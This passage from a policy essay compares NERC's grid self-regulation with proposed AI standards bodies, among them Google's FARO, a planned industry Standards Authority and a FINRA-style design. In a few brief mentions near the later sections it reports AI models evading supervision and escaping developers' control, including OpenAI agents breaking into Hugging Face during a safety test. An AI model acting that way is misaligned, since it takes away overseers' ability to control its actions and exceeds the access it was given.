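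The remedy is harder to agree on. Government pressure can get standards written faster. FERC ordered one on monitoring traffic inside utilities' networks, CIP-015, and NERC developed it in about a year. But a former auditor and drafter in Sahin and colleagues' study feared that few people understood how much it would demand of utilities. Officials who took over more of the work would still need to learn from the people who run the equipment, now including the owners of new solar, wind and battery plants. FERC's auditors found in 2026 that some of those owners did not yet realise that the standards applied to them.

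## What does the argument imply for AI safety standards written with AI developers?

Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg meant their lessons to apply to public risks in general. Their abstract doesn't mention AI, so applying the argument to AI safety standards is an inference, but a fairly direct one, because several people now want to regulate AI through a body like NERC.

Christopher Covino, a cybersecurity policy adviser, proposed this in a 2024 essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He thought American policy put duties on the banks and hospitals that use AI but not on the companies that build it, which he compared to regulating drivers and ignoring carmakers. He thought a new government regulator was politically impossible, but an industry body under federal oversight might have a chance, since Republicans had sponsored a similar plan for the cybersecurity of water utilities and that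 industry had supported it. Covino expected objections about capture and lax standards, so he wanted Congress to provide a technically competent supervisor and give civil society a say. He also warned that the grid's self-regulation had taken decades to evolve.

### From Google's proposal to a plan without the government

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, and lists NERC first among the organizations it would be modeled on. Any company that had developed a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models, would become a member. The first test Google suggests is whether training the model took 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology would soon replace this with a test of whether the model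 could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't specify the proportions. A federal agency would supervise the FARO and could veto its decisions.

The first audits would be procedural. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework. Suppose a framework requires 200 test questions about cyberattacks. The auditor would confirm that the company had asked them, but would not assess whether the answers could reveal a dangerous model. Substantive audits would begin once the FARO had adopted benchmarks. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings before the final report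 went to the FARO in confidence.

In July, according to Thomas (2026) in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it running before the end of the year. His model was FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American brokerage firms. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry and the administration could soon converge on such a body, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

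Instead, the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Zuckerberg reportedly also advised President Trump against an industry standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

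The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the companies' work on a standards body on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its progress since September is unclear.

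The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. When the reports appeared, its founders had not decided who could join or whether it would test models itself.

| | NERC | FARO, as Google proposes it | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding under an act of Congress, with fines | Binding on members | None in law; no enforcement powers announced |
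| Supervisor | FERC | A federal agency, not yet chosen, with a veto | None |
| Who drafts | Teams of industry experts, subject to an industry ballot | The FARO, working with federal experts | The authority, which three developers are setting up |
| Who audits | Mostly six regional organizations; FERC's staff lead some audits | Independent auditors that the developers hire | Outside auditors that the authority certifies |

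Without a government supervisor, the authority would be closer to NERC's voluntary predecessor and would not be a self-regulatory organization (SRO) in the usual sense. AI developers also can't pass the cost of safety on to captive customers, as the old utility monopolies could.

### Who decides what a safe model is?

NERC's drafters at least agreed that they wanted to prevent blackouts. People are still working out what a safe AI model is and how to recognise one. Google concedes that substantive benchmarks don't yet exist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, finds that the developers' own frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Governments haven't settled the matter either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares bills in US states with foreign rules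 and finds that they differ in key definitions and in what they cover.

The people who draft the first tests will therefore influence what the whole field learns. Google's planned membership test covers cyberattacks and weapons but not the danger of a model escaping human control. Yet ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined many other organizations in a September letter to the Senate that cited incidents of this kind. Under Google's test, a developer whose model was mediocre at biology and hacking but prone to evading supervision might not have to join the FARO. Companies would hire specialists in the dangers that the test measured, and auditors would learn to look for those dangers. After a few years, the profession could be well trained in them but know much less about loss of control.

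Procedural audits are a reasonable start when nobody can yet write good tests of substance. They resemble the CIP rule on patching, which lets the utility decide how to respond to a known flaw. But an AI developer would also choose which dangers to address. Google also wants the FARO to build on existing frameworks such as Google DeepMind's, so a framework that a company wrote for its own use could become the first draft of a binding standard.

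Something similar may already be happening under a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported doubts about enforcement before the government had released the text. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. The auditors will therefore be hired before the standards they are supposed to check are in place, and may help to shape them. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

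### What different people know

Developers know how they trained a model and can study it long before anyone else. Security agencies know things about weapons and hostile states that they can't publish, which is why Google wants some of the FARO's staff to hold security clearances. Outside researchers may look for failures that a developer would rather not find, and people who depend on AI at work know the problems its mistakes cause.

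Suppose a team has to decide when a model should refuse questions about dangerous viruses. A developer can measure how often it refuses. A weapons specialist knows which steps in making a weapon are hard, and so which answers matter. A hospital laboratory worker knows that a refusal during an outbreak could delay a diagnosis, much as a lockout could delay a grid operator. Without the others' knowledge, each of them could write a rule that looked sensible but did harm.

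NERC takes requests and comments from the public, but Google proposes no such procedure for the FARO. Google expects the FARO to work with federal experts and draw on industry practice and existing standards bodies, but doesn't give outside researchers or affected people a role in the drafting.

The planned authority may do somewhat better. 李 reports that its organizers have considered Beth Barnes, who heads the independent evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's AI testing centre, as possible scientific advisers, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. But an adviser has less influence than a drafter. Some people in the industry also fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry and shut developers of open models out of the drafting. NERC has been criticised for favouring established companies, which gives some grounds for that fear.

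Confidential audits would limit what outsiders could learn. But a FARO could publish general lessons each year, as FERC's staff do, without giving away trade secrets.

### A supervisor that can judge the rules

A federal veto does little good if the officials who hold it can't tell a good standard from a bad one. FERC probably couldn't have ordered so many changes to the first CIP standards without people who understood them. The SEC has more experience overseeing SROs than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

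Thomas would build a supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that already does some model testing. But CAISI is in a weak position. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that its director left in July. Some members of the companies' working group doubted that CAISI had enough resources to test frontier models properly.

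More money for salaries would solve only part of the problem. If Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg are right, people develop much of the expertise where they do the work, which for frontier models is mostly inside the companies. Officials would have to take part in the testing, because reading the results would not teach them enough.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organizations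 for testing.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Evaluators working beside developers every day would learn a great deal, but they may also come to share the developers' view of which risks are acceptable.

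ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write them. This line is hard to draw, because a developer that supplies the test questions, the data and the vocabulary has written part of the rule, even if an official signs the final text. ARI's demand that a public authority make the final decision still makes sense, because an official can reject what the developers offer or ask someone else for an alternative.

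Companies can also influence the statute they are supervised under, as the power industry did with section 215. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. This is one critic's reading, but it suggests that researchers looking for capture in AI should start with how the statute is drafted.

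### Thomas's safeguards

Thomas thinks careful design can prevent capture. On his board, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The companies would elect the industry governors jointly, so no company would be entitled to its own seat. The supervisor would decide which companies count as frontier developers, because existing members would gain from defining the term in their own favor. Google's plan, by contrast, would let the FARO develop the test for its own membership.

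Under Thomas's proposal, the supervisor could write a rule itself if the SRO failed to respond adequately to a request for one. FERC is not allowed to do this. Thomas expects companies to draft promptly to keep the supervisor from stepping in. Experience with the grid partly supports him, since NERC wrote its network-monitoring standard fairly quickly once FERC ordered it. But the threat works only if companies believe the supervisor could write a competent rule, so the supervisor needs experts.

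The weakest part of the design is how independent governors are chosen. Each candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas wants governors the industry respects, but the companies could use this veto to reject anyone likely to be strict.

An independent majority would also achieve little if all its information came from the companies. Thomas would give the SRO its own staff, paying AI engineers around $1 million a year, and have companies lend experts to the committees that draft the rules. This would keep the drafters up to date, but an engineer who expects to return to her employer has a reason to avoid rules it would dislike. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's argument suggests inviting people from security agencies, universities and independent testing groups to the same committees, since much of the new expertise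 would develop there.

His proposal for safety officers also fits Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's argument well. Each company would appoint officers, who would meet in a standing committee modelled on one of NERC's and could warn the board directly. Those who sign off on evaluations might need a licence from the SRO. An officer whose licence was valid at any company would find it easier to refuse a manager who wanted a favourable result. The SRO would create a profession as it wrote the rules, as happened with OT security.

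None of this would satisfy the organizations that signed the September letter, because they want the Senate to have the government, not the companies, set the standards. Thomas admits that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding and high salaries, but he doesn't believe it would. He also notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board would be better protected from political pressure.

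These are good reasons to consider a supervised SRO. But they depend partly on a prediction about Congress, where the three leading bills would all use a regulator in the Commerce Department. They support the planned Standards Authority even less, because Thomas's design relies on compulsory membership, binding rules and a supervisor that can step in, and the authority would have none of these.

### Where the grid is a poor guide

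Even a faithful copy of NERC would operate in a very different industry. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. NERC's weighted ballot would make little difference among a few developers, each of which could see how a proposed test would affect its rivals. Thomas regards this rivalry as useful because companies want their competitors inspected, but it could equally lead them to settle on tests they all already pass. Utilities had a stronger reason to watch one another because their lines are connected. An AI developer may gain customers when a rival has trouble, although a bad enough accident could bring restrictions on all developers. Rivals that set rules together may also break antitrust law, and Thomas proposes that Congress exempt them.

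Thomas expects an industry body to write rules faster than a government agency could, but NERC's slow drafting is a reason to doubt this. At the same pace, an AI standard might first apply to models that nobody had started to train when drafting began. Standards that set a goal and let developers choose the method would last longer, and frontier developers, unlike small utilities, have plenty of specialists to apply them.

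The grid also has clear physical boundaries because power plants can't leave the country, whereas anyone can download an open-weight AI model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters). Thomas would make companies that deploy foreign models in the United States responsible for meeting the rules, but he accepts that determined individuals would evade them.

Finally, the grid's engineers had a long history of failures to learn from. AI has produced incidents too, such as when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, during a safety test. But according to the September letter, AI companies have not been fully transparent about the times they lost control of unreleased models. Rules on reporting incidents may therefore be the most useful thing the planned authority could produce, if people outside the companies can read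 the reports.
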